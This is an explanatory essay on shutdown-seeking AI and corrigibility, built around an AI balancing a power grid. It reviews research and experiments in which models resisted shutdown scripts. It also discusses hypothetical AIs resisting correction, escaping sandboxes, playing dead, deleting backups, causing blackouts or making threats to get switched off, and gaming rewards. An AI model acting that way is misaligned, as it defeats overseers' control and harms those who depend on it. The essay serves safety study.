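# Shutdown-seeking AI in systems that critical infrastructure depends on

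## Why an AI's off switch becomes a problem when others rely on the AI

Shutdown-seeking AI is a proposed type of AI system whose only or highest final goal is to be switched off. The idea comes from AI safety research and is meant as a failsafe. If the system turns out more capable than its makers intended, it uses the extra ability to reach its own off switch and stops. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) set out versions of the proposal. Its appeal depends on the shutdown being harmless, which is a fair assumption in a laboratory but doubtful when the system helps run a power grid.

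Suppose a utility hands the balancing of a regional power grid to an AI. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, so the AI constantly adjusts the output of power stations and batteries. Its makers gave it the final goal of being switched off. They put the switch behind security controls that only a skilled hacker could get past, because hacking was the ability they feared most. The AI cannot reach the switch, so it balances the grid in return for the utility's promise to switch it off one day. In the second year, the utility retires its old dispatch software, and most of the people who used to do the balancing move to other jobs. After three years of good service, on a cold January evening, the AI finds a flaw in the security controls and switches itself off.

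This is a success by the proposal's standard, because the AI gained a dangerous ability and used it only to turn itself off. But the control room staff must now balance the grid without the AI, and few of them are in practice. If generation and consumption differ by too much, automatic protection starts to disconnect customers and power stations.

### Why most goals give an AI a reason to stay on

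The case for giving an AI the goal of being shut down depends on the difference between final goals and subgoals. An agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to achieve something, pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal as a means to another goal. If someone saves money to visit a sister abroad, the visit is the final goal and saving is a subgoal. If the sister moves in next door, they no longer need to save for the trip.

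In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Conitzer quotes at length, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the standard illustration of how staying on becomes a subgoal. A machine's objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will understand that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it acquires the further objective of disabling the off switch. It doesn't need to fear death to do this, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Russell puts it. The same applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, and Russell expects AI systems to protect their own existence given "more or less any definite objective".

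*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent trying to maximise almost any utility function, a numerical score that ranks outcomes from worse to better, will score higher if it keeps running. The agent will also do badly by its current function if its programmers replace that function with another. It therefore has a reason to resist correction as well as shutdown, even when it knows that its programmers made a mistake.

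Russell argues that an AI with "more or less" any objective has a reason to disable its off switch. Conitzer focuses on that qualifier and identifies one exception, an AI whose objective is to be switched off. Staying on prevents such an AI from achieving its objective, so the grid AI had no reason to disable its switch and was always motivated to look for it.

Researchers disagree about how strongly ordinary goals favour staying on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for human preferences, and that staying on could serve one of them without serving the whole set. The experiments Thorstad reviews have mixed results. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable,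 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the task put nobody at risk. Still, the results suggest that models tend to resist shutdown in some set-ups and that clear instructions remove much of this tendency.

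### The shutdown problem and corrigibility

Two definitions of good behaviour around an off switch recur in this literature. The narrower belongs to the shutdown problem, which Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes as the problem of designing an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent the pressing of the button, or to cause it.
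3. The rest of the time, it pursues its goals competently.

The third condition rules out machines that are easy to switch off but do nothing useful. Thornley worries that if developers have to choose between a useful agent and one they can shut down, some will choose the useful one. He uses three theorems about agents' preferences to argue that meeting all three conditions together is hard. The grid AI breaks the second condition because it caused its own shutdown that evening, when nobody had decided that it should stop.

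Corrigibility is the wider notion, an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction or shutdown by its developers. Soares and colleagues ask for at least four things:

1. The agent tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as the shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
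4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds further systems, and it builds new agents only if they are corrigible too.

An agent could satisfy Thornley's three conditions and still fall short here, for instance by leaving a broken button broken.

Neither list mentions the people who rely on the agent. Soares and colleagues come close near the end of their paper, where they ask what "shutting down" would mean for an AI that has begun to put up a building. The AI may endanger people nearby if it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, but parts of the AI must stay active for hours or days if it first takes down what it has built. They leave the question open and call specifying safe shutdown a difficult problem in its own right.

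Thorstad rewrites the conditions so that they apply only in stated circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. The rewritten version also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since it might be better for an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe to encourage a shutdown. Thorstad focuses on circumstances in which the agent's own actions threaten human survival. The stated circumstances could naturally also include a January evening when the grid is near its limit, though Thorstad does not discuss this case.

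### When "off" is not the same as "safe"

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, health care, transport and payments, whose failure endangers life or the economy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, the official US definition comes from a 2001 law and covers systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The United States designates sixteen such sectors. IEEE's *Critical Infrastructure* notes that they depend on one another.

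AI is already entering critical infrastructure. In December 2025 the US cyber-security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that runs pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The risks the agencies describe include process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures, and they ask owners to manage both so that services stay available.

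The dependents of an AI are the people and systems that would be harmed if it stopped working. They are often less directly connected to it than one expects. When a nursery school closes for the day, its dependents include the parents who stay at home and the hospital ward where one of those parents is a nurse. The stopping cost is the harm that the stop does to dependents, apart from any harm the AI was doing. If a bus company suspends a village's only driver for drinking, the passengers who miss their appointments bear a stopping cost, even though the company may be right to suspend the driver.

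A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. Traffic lights with a faulty controller can flash amber in every direction, which is safer than going dark. For a lift, being off is nearly the same as being safe, because the brakes grip when the power fails and the passengers wait in the car for an engineer. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying to reach its safe state, which is on the ground. Open Security Architecture reproduces a US government security control that applies the same logic. Under it, nuclear power plants and air traffic control can revert to a predefined safe mode, in which they keep running selected functions only.

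Goldstein and Robinson write that "shutdown is a safe goal" because an AI stops acting once it is off. This reasoning covers harm that the AI does by acting, but not harm from work left undone. A lift can stay where it is when the AI controlling it stops, but a power grid is more like an aircraft in flight. Its state keeps changing because customers keep switching on kettles.

Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order while the essential ones continue. For example, a phone with 10% of its battery left dims the screen and suspends background updates, but can still make calls. The purpose, according to TechTarget's *graceful degradation*, is to prevent catastrophic failure. Conitzer also wants a powerful AI to shut down "gracefully", but uses the word to mean without influencing the world much. The two senses can conflict, because an AI that spends an hour handing over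 control of a power grid influences the world a good deal.

A fallback is whatever takes over when the AI stops, such as people, older software or a second supplier. A shop that accepts cash when the card terminal fails has a fallback, provided the till does not need the same network. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a backup helps only if it is sufficiently independent of the failure it covers. CSF Tools' *CP-2*, a US government control on contingency planning, lists orderly degradation, shutdown and fallback to manual operation as separate actions, and preparing for one of them does not prepare a utility for the others.

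### Four ways for an AI to stop

The grid could have lost its AI in other ways on the same evening. A patient whose home dialysis machine had just stopped could not tell these causes apart, and the spoiled food and halted factories might cost the same amount, but the remedies differ depending on the cause.

| Event | In the grid case | What would help dependents |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops itself | It gets past the security controls and uses its off switch | A different goal or a better barrier; a fallback without the same goal |
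| Its operator stops it | The utility suspects a fault and switches it off | A rehearsed handover at a quiet hour |
| A government orders a stop | A ministry bans the model on security grounds | Legal rules on notice and on essential services |
| It fails by accident | A server overheats | Spare hardware, repair, a second copy of the AI |

Confusing a hardware failure with a shutdown the AI sought leads to the wrong precaution. A second copy of the AI on another server protects against overheating, but it is little help if the AI seeks shutdown, because the copy has the same goal and can probably use the same flaw to shut itself down.

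When an operator has to stop an AI, the more likely problem is that the stop comes too late. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch an AI off, yet be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. They list six factors that determine the practical power to intervene: whether people can locate the harmful process, whether they can observe what it does, whether anyone has effective authority to act, whether the relevant parts can be isolated, how far important functions depend on the system, and whether independent fallbacks exist. They give no formula for weighing these factors. A physical off switch addresses at most part of the fourth, the ability to isolate the relevant parts.

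On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access by any foreign national to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a clear statutory process. Its other models stayed available, so customers who could switch had a fallback. The episode is evidence of how abruptly a government order can stop an AI, but the statement doesn't mention utilities or hospitals, and the episode doesn't show how such a stop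 would affect a grid.

Governments may want stronger powers than that. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues for letting authorities shut down, for example, a data centre running an AI outside anyone's control. It also suggests further research into ways of stopping an AI that has spread across personal computers, including switching off parts of the electrical grid, which would itself be an infrastructure failure.

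### Three positions, and little on infrastructure

Researchers disagree about which of these stops an AI should be built to allow or to seek. Goldstein and Robinson would build AI that seeks shutdown but faces barriers to shutdown until it does useful work or gains a dangerous ability. Conitzer supports this approach with many reservations. Soares and colleagues, as well as Thornley, look for AI that stops only when told to. An agent that neither seeks nor resists being switched off is called shutdown-neutral. The third position makes stopping depend on its consequences. Its clearest source is Carey and Everitt's requirement that shutdown should not cause harm, summarised in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025).

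Very little has been written on how any of the three would fare inside critical infrastructure. The most direct treatment is a short passage in Conitzer's paper on people who come to depend on an AI that later manages to shut itself down. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security risks that advanced AI brings to critical infrastructure, lists corrigibility among many research questions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes an imagined scenario in which nations pull AI out of critical infrastructure and public services degrade, but the nations do this because the AI has seized control of energy systems.

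AI safety theorists have mostly studied agents with goals and assumed that stopping them is safe. Infrastructure planners know that stopping can be dangerous, but they plan for equipment that has no goal of shutting down. Most conclusions about a shutdown-seeking AI in a power grid therefore have to be inferred by combining work from both fields, and they are less certain than either field's findings on its own subject.

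## The case for AI that wants to be switched off

The mathematics of a shutdown goal is simple and comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the moment after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The paper proves that an agent that maximises its total reward treats death like a state it can never leave and in which it always earns zero reward.

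The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on what it earns while it is running. Suppose it can either work for three more hours or stop now:

- At +0.5 an hour, working earns 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and stopping earns 0, so the agent works.
- At −0.5 an hour, working earns 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 and stopping earns 0, so the agent stops.

The only difference between the two cases is that someone has subtracted 1 from the hourly reward. This reverses the agent's behaviour because the reward for being dead stays at zero. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would change nothing, just as taking ten marks off everybody's exam leaves the ranking as it was. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows how its environment works avoids any action that is certain to end it at once, provided that some alternative earns it some reward. If rewards are always negative,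 the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this result to build a tripwire, which stops or exposes an AI when it gains a specified ability. Ordinary tripwires need an explicit condition that the AI must not violate, and a clever enough AI may find a way round it. An AI with negative rewards has no reason to look for a way round, since it would end itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so. They also warn that such an agent "will pose a safety risk in itself" and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. The agents in the proofs are idealisations that no computer could run, and they caution that real ones may behave differently.

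A more practical difficulty is that an agent of this kind shuts itself down instead of doing its job, which is why *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes it as fairly safe but not very useful.

### Putting the button in a safe

Goldstein and Robinson get useful work out of such an agent by making shutdown hard to reach. They call these barriers an "unfriendly environment". The grid AI's security controls were a version of their first example, in which developers worried about hacking put the shutdown button in a safe. The safe opens only to someone who cracks its cryptographic codes, and the AI can earn access to it by completing tasks.

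Developers can adapt the barrier to other fears. They can publish the shutdown procedure on a website to guard against an AI that learns to use the internet, or put the button in the next room to guard against a robot that escapes from a locked room. They can even command the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey. Goldstein and Robinson call the approach "beneficial goal misalignment", because the AI's makers don't share its goal and its usefulness comes entirely from the obstacles they put in its way.

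Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for shutdown-seeking AI. One is that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. A developer who wants an AI to promote human flourishing must define flourishing and write a reward that captures it, and AIs often learn something slightly different from what the reward was meant to teach. In one case they cite, designers wanted a simulated hand to pick up a ball, but the AI learned to hover the hand in front of the ball, where it looked to the investigators like a grasp. Shutdown is less open to interpretation. They suggest defining it as computing use below some threshold, and training the AI with a button that earns a large reward each time the AI presses it. The same goal would work for an AI that runs a business and for one that writes code.

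Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes much the same idea and adds that the goal is easy to check by giving the AI the opportunity to end itself and seeing whether it does. This is a better test than asking the AI about its goals, but it isn't conclusive, because an AI with some other goal could switch itself off if it expected its makers to be reassured and switch it back on.

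*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that specification is so easy. Developers often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because an agent learns faster that way. In the paper's simplest model, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and then goes back to waiting. Suppose M is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each time step. An agent that keeps returning to the goal earns about 0.97 per time step on average. If the developers mistakenly set the reward for the intermediate state to 5, returning to the goal earns about 1.03 per time step in mistaken reward, while staying in the intermediate state for ever earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 at every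 time step.

An agent trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder to reach a key that would end the level. Its learned reward function gave it credit for being nearly there, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues point out that a shutdown goal could go wrong in the same way, since an AI rewarded for steps towards shutdown may stay on to keep collecting the reward. Their theorem covers only the simple model, and they only conjecture, in a single paragraph, that it applies to shutdown. A developer who rewarded only the button press, as Goldstein and Robinson propose, would avoid the problem, but the AI would learn more slowly. An AI with this flaw would keep a power grid running as before, and the utility would wrongly believe it had a tripwire.

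The next benefit is less entrenchment, Goldstein and Robinson's term for endlessly securing a goal that the AI has already reached. Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it may be 99.999% sure of success, but it can always become a little surer by making more or recounting them, and if nothing else matters to it, it will keep using up resources. An AI that has shut down can't do this. It could only secure its goal beforehand, and Goldstein and Robinson expect little of that. If it first tried to disempower humanity to make certain of its shutdown, it would risk being stopped before it reached the switch, so it does better to make a reasonable attempt straight away. They also observe that a thinking agent can't wrongly believe that it no longer exists, though it can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips.

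This argument is weaker for an AI that its owners will want to restart. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between AIs that want temporary shutdown and AIs that want permanent shutdown. An AI that wants temporary shutdown might first set up cyber-defences so that nobody can disable it for good while it is off. They think an AI that wants permanent shutdown has less reason to take such steps. But a utility would quickly try to restart an AI that ran its grid, so an AI that wanted never to run again would have a reason to delete the backups before it stopped. Commenters on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post that independently proposes the same design, raise a more extreme version of this worry, in which the AI leaves behind a successor to kill everyone who might restart it.

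The last benefit, and in Goldstein and Robinson's view perhaps the biggest, is that a shutdown-seeking AI acts as a tripwire. Developers can monitor an AI fairly closely in the laboratory, but monitoring thousands of deployed copies is expensive. A shutdown-seeking AI does part of this monitoring itself, because if it gains the ability that its barrier tests for, it shuts down, and its owners learn from the shutdown that it had the ability.

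Goldstein and Robinson doubt that such an AI would be keener than other AIs to acquire dangerous abilities, even though it could use them to shut itself down, because hacking is useful for almost any goal. They add that an AI with this ability is safer if it uses it only to switch itself off. They also list failures that the tripwire would miss. An AI with some other goal might behave well during testing so that its makers release it, and an AI that could change its own goals might lose the wish to shut down.

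### Shutdown first, useful work second

In Goldstein and Robinson's design, the AI works because its owners have promised to switch it off. Conitzer considers that design and a second one, in which the AI's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal, if it fails at that, is to be helpful. An AI of modest ability fails to get itself shut down, so it tries to be helpful. The shutdown goal is only a failsafe, so developers can still use every other technique they have to make the secondary goal safe.

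Negative rewards can produce this ordering. Suppose the AI receives a reward of −0.1 for an hour of good work and −1 for an hour of bad work. It would prefer to stop and receive zero, but while it can't stop, it prefers good work to bad. Martin and colleagues do not discuss this case, though it satisfies the conditions of their theorem.

Conitzer's barrier consists of two sandboxes, one inside the other. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. The AI starts in the inner one and communicates with people through a narrow interface, such as text messages. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability can escape it quickly. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the inner and outer walls. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it, because an AI that got through it could shut itself down in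 some more destructive way.

Matching the exits to the dangers is the difficult part. An AI that could manipulate its users through text messages would be dangerous even inside the inner sandbox. Conitzer therefore suggests adding puzzles about what other people believe and intend, and opening the inner wall when the AI solves them. These puzzles should be easier than manipulating someone. To detect unrestricted web access, developers could set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when the AI visits it. Because the AI wants to set off these tripwires, it has no reason to hide an ability from its developers if using that ability leads to shutdown.

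### Four assumptions behind a proof of safety

Could anyone prove that this works? Conitzer sketches an informal theorem, mainly to show how much it would have to assume. It describes each AI by a capabilities vector, a list of scores with one entry for each ability. Say that an AI is dangerous at 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion. The theorem assumes four things about every such dangerous level:

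1. Some level that is lower on every score, say 5 and 4, is enough to break out of the inner sandbox, and so is every level above it.
2. Developers will test an AI that lies between the two, say at 6 and 5, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
4. The developers will then immediately stop building stronger AI.

If all four hold, nobody creates a dangerous AI. Anyone about to build one would already have built a weaker one, watched it shut itself down, and stopped.

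Suppose the first assumption is false because the developers overlooked a danger. They provided exits for hacking and persuasion, but the AI becomes expert at designing pathogens. This skill doesn't help it get through the inner wall, so it stays inside and keeps answering questions, and nobody receives a warning. As Conitzer points out, the developers may be lucky and the AI may learn to hack first, but then their safety depends on the order in which its abilities appear.

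The second assumption fails if ability jumps from one model to the next. If one model scores 4 and 3 and its successor scores 8 and 6, the first AI able to break out is already dangerous. It may still press the button, but nobody will have seen a weaker model do so, and safety will depend on the AI having exactly the goal its makers intended.

Without the third assumption, an AI could stay where it is even though it is able to leave. Conitzer's example is a system that learned in earlier training to complete all its objectives. Given two goals, it postpones the shutdown until it has finished the secondary one as well as possible, perhaps making major changes to the world along the way. To the developers, this delay looks the same as the sandbox having contained the AI, so they go on to build a more capable one.

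The fourth assumption concerns how people respond to a shutdown. A company that has just lost a valuable model may restart it with stronger barriers, and an operator whose service depends on the model has even more reason to do so.

Though Conitzer does not say so, the theorem implies that if its assumptions hold, the shutdown that gives the warning happens during evaluation, when no infrastructure depends on the AI. But the theorem treats each AI's abilities as fixed, so it does not cover an AI that passes its evaluation, is deployed at a utility and learns to hack three years later.

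Conitzer also considers a weaker claim, that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures can help and never hurts. Even this can't be proved in general, because an AI that escaped everyone's control might happen to turn out well, and the shutdown goal would have prevented that. Conitzer is willing to set that possibility aside. But when the AI runs a grid, the shutdown goal can also hurt by giving the system one more way to fail. Customers who depend on the system may be worse off even if everyone else is safer.

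### Misbehaving in order to be switched off

The best-known objection is that an AI that wants to be shut down will try to make people shut it down. Soares and colleagues raised this objection before anyone had worked out the proposal in detail, and it led them to look for an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, an AI that makes pictures of animals might make disturbing ones until its users shut it down. They divide the objection into two complaints. The AI may harm people to get itself shut down, which would make it unsafe, or people may shut it down so often that it is useless.

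They reply that this is a fault in the barrier, and that a shutdown goal lets developers find such faults safely. When the AI misbehaves, developers switch it off, which does no harm, and build a new version that gains less from misbehaving. One way to do this is a "slow shutdown", in which the operator reduces the AI's computing power until it is almost off, with too little left to manipulate anyone or speed up the process. An AI that expects this should conclude that doing its job is a better route to shutdown.

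An early draft argued that successful manipulation would do people no significant harm, since the only result would be that the AI shut down. Readers in an online discussion objected that the harm comes before the shutdown. They argued that if the task is hard, failing catastrophically is a much easier way for the AI to get switched off than completing it, and that an AI that can do more damage has no obvious reason to stop at threats.

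A defender of the proposal replied that any AI whose goal depends on human behaviour might resort to extortion, and that people should commit to switching a shutdown-seeking AI off as soon as it makes a plausible threat. One critic responded that if an AI threatens to blow up a building to get money for a staples factory, its victims will try to switch it off, and that prospect is some deterrent. The deterrent is missing if the AI wants to be switched off, because its victims' best defence gives it what it is demanding.

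The published paper no longer claims that shutdown would be the only result. It acknowledges that an AI might behave "in the most annoying or dangerous ways possible" to get itself stopped, but argues that a decisive objection would have to show that no barrier can prevent this. The critic seems to have the stronger argument where a single act can do great damage, because learning from failures works only if the failures do little damage.

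An AI that runs a power grid already controls the output of power stations, so it could provoke its owners into switching it off by causing a few blackouts, without learning anything new. If they kept a promise to switch it off at the first threat, the control room staff would have to run the grid without it. Slow shutdown would be no better for customers, because an AI with too little computing power to manipulate anyone probably has too little to balance supply and demand. Goldstein and Robinson designed slow shutdown as a deterrent, not as a way of handing over work. They do not discuss infrastructure, so these conclusions are inferred from their proposal.

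### What the AI takes shutdown to mean

Other objections concern the goal that the AI learns. If developers reward it for pressing a button, it may come to care about the button itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button from the off switch so that it could keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson concede the point and suggest using the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues to build the goal deeper into the training. But an AI that cares only about ceasing to exist may not mind how it does so. In Conitzer's example, it could blow up the world. Conitzer proposes combining the two goals, so that the AI's goal is to shut down by pressing the button.

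Gunter and colleagues found a related gap in an otherwise reassuring result. They model shutdown as a set of states that an agent can't leave, and ask whether an agent that reliably shuts down in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. They prove that, for agents that come close to maximising their reward, a small enough change raises the guaranteed limit on the average time to shutdown by only one step. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. A very small change can create such a state. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as computing use below a threshold, which might create such a state if an AI could keep its recorded use low while running somewhere else.

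The meaning of "itself" is also unclear. A modern AI may run as many copies at once, and its owners may compress it, retrain it or let it write its own successor. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that an AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to be sure of ending them. An AI with a narrow idea of itself could instead shut down and leave other AIs running.

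A shutdown-seeking AI may build other AIs that do not share its goal. If its owners promise to switch it off once it has made enough paperclips, for example, it might build specialised AIs to speed up the work. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build them carefully. Like human developers, it would face the risk that a new AI learns the wrong goal, and it might use the same solution by making the new AIs seek shutdown too.

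In the online discussion, a critic asked why a shutdown-seeking AI would care what another AI does afterwards, since its goal concerns only its own shutdown. Goldstein answered that an AI with human-level intelligence will have some idea of what counts as itself. For agents that keep their memories as written text, he suggested, shutdown could mean that the agent stops adding to the text. The critic was not persuaded, because a program with a frozen memory file can still act and can copy itself to other machines. Gunter and colleagues propose that designers count a shutdown as safe only if the AI has created no remote helpers, though they admit that this may be hard to measure. The critic's question still lacks a good answer, because an AI would need its helpers to be safe only for as long as it needed them.

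Conitzer adds that an AI about to shut down might stay on briefly to help similar AIs shut down as well. Some theories of rational choice recommend this because, if it helps the others, they are probably reasoning in the same way and helping it. Conitzer admits that the scenario may seem fanciful, and suggests rewording the goal as shutdown without help from other AIs. If AIs running neighbouring grids did help each other shut down, a failure at one utility could spread to others.

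### Keeping the goal, and keeping the AI at work

A shutdown-seeking AI lets people switch it off, but Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might resist the removal of its shutdown goal, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. They don't regard this as a serious fault. In their view, an AI that its owners can always switch off is safe even if they can't correct it.

Three years into a contract, a utility's managers might realise how much the region depends on their shutdown-seeking AI and decide that it should no longer want to be switched off. The AI could resist that change. It would accept being switched off and replaced, but this is safe only if the utility has a replacement.

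Conitzer considers the worry that an AI would spend all its time trying to reach the shutdown button and never do its job. This might well happen if someone simply gave the goals to one of today's language models. Conitzer replies that developers can set things up so that the AI does best by giving up after a short while and getting on with its work. Companies would also have a strong commercial incentive to build AIs that make such decisions well. The setup would need some care, because an AI that ranks even the smallest chance of shutdown above any amount of useful work can be expected to keep trying for as long as any chance remains. Promising to switch the AI off in return for good work seems a better remedy, because the work then becomes a route to shutdown too.

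That promise is also a threat to keep the AI running if it refuses. A commenter on the *Mr. Meeseeks* post argued that a clever AI would not give in to this threat, because it wants not to exist, and nobody would have a reason to create AIs of its kind if they were known to refuse such bargains. The post's author replied that the tripwire is meant for this case, and that it has succeeded if the AI becomes clever enough to reason this way and shuts itself down instead of working.

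The commenter saw more sense in a smaller version of the idea, in which the AI has no task, but did not expect that to work either. Developers would make each new model want only to shut itself down, and treat the first one that succeeded as a "fire alarm" about how capable later models would be. The author thought this version was better than the original because it needed fewer assumptions. Another reader objected on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes not to exist, since it might suffer, and the author added this objection to the post's list of problems.

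### Using the goal only during development

Goldstein and Robinson's own proposal would keep shutdown-seeking AI out of everyday use. They say this would avoid a "safety tax", safety researchers' term for the usefulness that developers give up in exchange for safety. If a shutdown-seeking AI keeps manipulating its users into switching it off, the tax is high, and some companies will build something more useful and less safe.

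In their alternative, developers first build shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, since a mistake at this stage should end in a harmless shutdown. Once they trust the process, they use it to build and release AIs with other final goals. A utility might then buy an AI whose goal is to balance the grid well. That AI would not try to get itself shut down, though the utility's engineers would still need a fallback for faults and deliberate stops.

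The drawback, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, is that the released AI no longer works as a tripwire. If it learns to hack, its goal gives it no reason to shut itself down, and it once again has the ordinary reasons to stay on. The utility's protection then depends on how well tests of the shutdown-seeking AI predict the behaviour of the released one. Gunter and colleagues' result offers little help, because it covers near-optimal agents in settings with similar rewards, and replacing the final goal changes the rewards completely. The two-step method therefore removes the danger that a grid's AI will shut itself down while customers depend on it, but it also removes the automatic shutdown that was the main reason for giving an AI this goal.

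## The case for AI that stops only when told to

A utility could instead look for an AI that leaves the decision to shut it down to people. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The detonator is not enough to keep people safe, because the AI can try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong suggests making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it has no reason to interfere.

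Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the same idea with a switch that changes the AI from one utility function to another.

### Compensating an agent for its shutdown

Soares and colleagues turned this into a formula. In their model an agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores its normal work, and another, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. Its overall utility is:

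- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + θ if somebody does

The correction term θ makes up the difference between what the agent expects in the two cases, given its first action:

θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

E stands for expected value, an average weighted by probability. Suppose the grid AI's expected value is 100 from balancing the grid and 10 from shutting down, and there is a 20% chance that the operator will press the button. Without the correction, its overall expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. Disabling the button would raise that to 100, so the AI has a reason to disable it. With the correction, θ is 90 and shutting down is worth 10 + 90 = 100. The expected value is then 100 whatever happens to the button, so the AI gains nothing by interfering with it.

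θ always makes the shutdown case worth as much to the agent as the normal case, so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues admit that it therefore has no incentive to preserve its own ability to respond. If the connection between the button and the agent breaks, the agent gains nothing by making the effort to repair it.

By the same arithmetic, the AI does better if it doesn't prepare a handover. Suppose the grid AI could spend an hour writing instructions for the control room. This would lower the value of its normal work from 100 to 99 and raise the value of a shutdown from 10 to 40. The correction would shrink from 90 to 59, so the AI would get 99 whether or not anyone pressed the button. Without the instructions it gets 100, so it doesn't write them. Soares and colleagues do not discuss handovers, but this follows from their formula.

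They also found that an indifferent agent may "manage the news" by arranging in advance for someone to press the button if things look bad. Suppose a mild winter is worth 120 to the grid AI and a harsh one 80, and the two are equally likely. If the AI can arrange for a harsh forecast to trigger the button, it goes unpressed only in mild winters. E[U_N | not pressed] then rises from 100 to 120, and the correction gives the AI 120 in harsh winters too. The AI would therefore have a reason to have itself switched off in harsh winters, when its customers need it most.

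The research institute MIRI conceded in its 2014 announcement of this work, *New paper*, that no proposal yet met all the requirements and that the problem remained "wide-open".

### Why capable agents tend to interfere with the button

Thornley instead asks which agents would interfere with the shutdown button. The diagram for the first theorem is a tree. The agent first chooses whether to try to prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone, or try to get it pressed. Each of these branches then forks on whether somebody presses the button, which is a matter of chance. If somebody does, the agent shuts down and the branch ends; otherwise, the agent carries on and makes further choices.

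Suppose an agent has three options that differ only in the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. The chance is 10% if the agent tries to prevent the press, 50% if it leaves the button alone and 90% if it tries to cause the press. An agent that prefers to keep running will choose the 10% option, and an agent that prefers to shut down will choose the 90% option. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are consistent in several ways, and that it doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button.

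An agent with no preference either way would have no reason to tamper, but the second theorem shows how rare that is. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6. If it has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long one with 4, it will prefer a long life with 5 facts to that short life.

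According to the third theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice. This is awkward for developers, because an agent needs patience to be useful.

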